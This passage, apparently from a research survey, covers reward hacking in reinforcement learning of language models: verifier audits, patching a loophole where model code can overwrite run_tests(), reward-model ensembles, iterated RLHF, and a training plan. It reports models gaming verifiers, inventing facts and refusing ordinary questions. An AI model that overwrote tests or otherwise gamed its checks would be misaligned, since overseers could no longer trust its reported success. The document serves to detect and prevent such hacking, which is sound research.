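The initial share of hacks fades, but constant pressure from the verifier's reward can keep some hacks from disappearing. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the upper bound on the share of hacks settles at 10%, and doubling the strength of the correction halves that bound. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack.

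The first tests of the method used small simulations (contextual bandits), where correct responses, hacks and rejected responses each started with a probability of one third. The correction made hacks rarer and correct responses more common throughout. Without step 5, both hacks and correct responses became rarer at first. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both made hacks more common. Hacking also stayed common when the audits always covered the same fixed set of responses and that set contained only a small share of the hacks. Random audits avoid this problem because any accepted response could be selected.

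The language-model test used the digit-replacement task in which GRPO had almost eliminated correct answers. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training | Audits per run | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, every accepted response audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

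None of these runs had a KL penalty, so it was the 72 correctness labels that made an existing hack rarer and the correct answer more common, which a limit on change could not have done. The projection in step 5 mattered less here than the theory suggests. Without it, the model still ended at 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. The projection only made the model improve faster, reaching 85.0% correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without it.

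The task suited auditing because hacks were common from the start and appeared in every batch. In the Leetcode run, by contrast, the untrained model attempted a hack only about once every four steps. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would catch one about every 17 steps, and each would count four times. Until the hack began to spread, most steps would therefore get no correction and the rest would get a noisy one. Nobody seems to have tried auditing on a hack this rare.

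### Repairing the verifier

Audits can also show a developer what to fix in the verifier. Li and colleagues found that it matters a great deal which errors the developer fixes. In this version of their multiplication environment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each of the 64 prompts, one shared by all prompts and one that differed from prompt to prompt. One patch removed the shared answer everywhere, and the other removed the 64 separate answers. The patches were therefore equal by a simple count, since each removed 64 accepted errors.

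At a learning rate of 0.001, the model's final accuracy was 98.7% when the shared error was patched and 90.9% when the separate errors were patched. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 55). The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the developer could not have told from it that one patch was worse.

This is one of the few experiments that vary a limit, here the learning rate, together with the quality of the reward. Choosing the wrong patch lowered accuracy by 8 points with the smaller of the two learning rates, instead of 38. The smaller rate therefore protected against a badly repaired verifier, but the better patch still gave higher accuracy. Like the group's other results, this one comes from a tiny model with errors that the researchers planted.

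Developers should group accepted errors by kind and first fix the kind that the model repeats on many prompts. The run_tests loophole is an extreme case, since it works on every problem. The environment defines run_tests() before it runs the model's code, so that code can overwrite the function. Defining run_tests() afterwards would close this loophole on all 992 problems. This fix is easier and more effective than any limit on policy change, but the developer has to know that the loophole exists.

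### Ensembles of reward models

A learned reward model can't be fixed by editing a single line of code. One alternative is to train several reward models and trust their scores only where they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach with a gold judge, training policies on either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

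The newest comparison is less encouraging. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and to follow the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. The figures show how often the gold judge preferred the policy's response to one written by a person:

| Task and policy | Before RL | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
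|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On AlpacaFarm, training on one reward model made the policies worse. The ensemble prevented this, but its policies ended about where they had started. On summaries, where one reward model was good enough to learn from, the ensemble did worse in all four cases. So the ensemble behaved much like a strict limit. The comparison is a little unfair to ensembles, because Ono and colleagues used smaller models in the ensemble to keep the total size similar, and four of the six results come from single runs. But using larger reward models didn't fix the ensemble's poor results for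 Pythia 1B.

Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs instead of separate fine-tuning runs of one model, but that all the members still share some failures. Using members from different companies may not be enough either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Qwen and on Llama both failed to check facts. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about as well as answers that didn't, even though the answers that adopted it had gold scores at least 0.4 standard deviations lower. Combining the two reward models in an ensemble would not correct this error.

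### Retraining the reward model

Fresh preference data gives the reward model examples of what the policy has learned to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold judge chose between them, and training continued with a new reward model.

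Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a little remained after four rounds with every method tested. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round. This roughly fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that the benefit of k stages grows with ln k. Under their formula, going from one stage to two adds 0.69 units, and going from three to four adds 0.29. The match is loose because the formula describes one continuous run.

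Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. The original policy was the most robust starting point for each round, although restarting from it throws away what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A developer who retrains the reward model but keeps the hacked policy may therefore get much less from the new data.

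### Limits combined with better information

Wang and colleagues combined a KL penalty (β = 0.005) with random audits. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters on learned reward models and used two larger reward models to produce a gold score. Without audits, the gold score rose and then levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score.

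They attribute the score's levelling off instead of falling to the KL penalty. In single runs, the gold score dropped from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 and 0.05. But the policies had serious faults even though the average score was stable. On 97% to 100% of test questions, policies trained on the Qwen-based reward model invented details about things that don't exist, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained on the Llama-based one stopped answering many ordinary factual questions. The Llama policy left 98% of these questions unanswered, up from 21% before training.

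Wang and colleagues audited some responses, replacing each one's proxy score with its gold score and adding a penalty if the proxy score was far too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Raising the share of audited responses from 2% to 20% improved the win rate by about 4 points, and rare audits with heavy penalties were barely better than no audits. Auditing responses at random worked as well, per audit, as targeting suspicious ones. With 512 responses per step for 600 steps, auditing 20% means about 61,000 audits, which is feasible for another model but hardly for a person.

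Ono and colleagues tested a different combination, which adds no information about the goal but makes more careful use of the reward model. The model's last step multiplies a vector of features by a vector of weights w. If a response's features differ from its group's average by a vector of length s, changing w by a length τ can change the response's advantage A by at most τs. The smallest change that could reverse the sign of the advantage is therefore

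$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{s}.$$

Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, so responses with fragile advantages count for less, and the most fragile count in the opposite direction. On summaries with Pythia 1B and a KL penalty of β = 0.01, this reweighting raised the win rate from 21% to 60%. The reweighted run also ended with a higher gold reward than the best checkpoint of the ordinary run, so the benefit went beyond what early stopping could achieve. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the reweighting. At least in this setting, good results required both the reweighting and the stronger KL penalty.

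No published experiment seems to have varied both the KL limit and the audit rate, so nobody knows how much a tighter limit reduces the number of audits a run needs.

### A plan for one run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model like Qwen3-4B on the 992 programming problems, with 256 responses per step for 200 steps. The developer suspects the tests have a loophole but doesn't know what it is. Nobody has tested the following plan as a whole, but its parts follow from the results so far.

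1. Look for the loophole before training. Sampling 16 responses per problem gives about 3,200 accepted ones. At the untrained model's hack rate of 0.09%, up to 14 of them would be hacks. Checking 300 at random would miss them all about a quarter of the time, and checking 1,000 would do so less than 1% of the time. Fix the errors that appear on the most problems first.
2. Use early stopping as the main limit, and save a checkpoint every 10 steps. A KL penalty strong enough to keep this hack below 1% would need a β of at least 1.24, which would hold back rare skills just as much. A small penalty, subtracted from the reward, is still worth adding if training is unstable.
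3. Score every checkpoint on 300 held-out problems, using different tests that run where the model's code can't reach them.
4. Audit a random 10% of accepted responses in every step. That is five to nine per step and about 1,400 over the run. Ten steps give about 70 audits, which have a 97% chance of including a hack if hacks make up 5% of accepted responses, but only a 50% chance if they make up 1%. At five minutes each, the whole run would take a person nearly 120 hours, so a strong model could do most audits while a person rechecks a sample.
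5. If an audit finds a hack, pause and repair the verifier. If that isn't possible, write a detector for this kind of hack, run it on every response and set the penalty by the formula above. Fining only the audited hacks would work badly. With one hack in ten audited, the fine would have to exceed 30 points, and rare, heavy fines did little in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.
6. Resume from a checkpoint well before the first hack the audits found, or from the original model if the hack had already spread.

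Even when the audits find nothing, the developer should pause if the training reward keeps rising for 20 or 30 steps while the held-out score stays flat, or if the same unusual code appears in accepted answers to unrelated problems. If the developer has added a detector, a falling solve rate may mean that false alarms are penalizing honest work. In that case, screening may be less likely than a penalty to reduce performance.

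The KL penalty matters more in a run with a learned reward model. A β between 0.005 and 0.01 worked in Ono and colleagues' experiments, though the right value depends on the reward scale. The developer could then plan two or three rounds of collecting fresh preferences, pooling them all and restarting from the original policy each time. The held-out check should include questions about invented people and books as well as plain factual questions, since an average score can hide that a policy has started making things up or refusing to answer.
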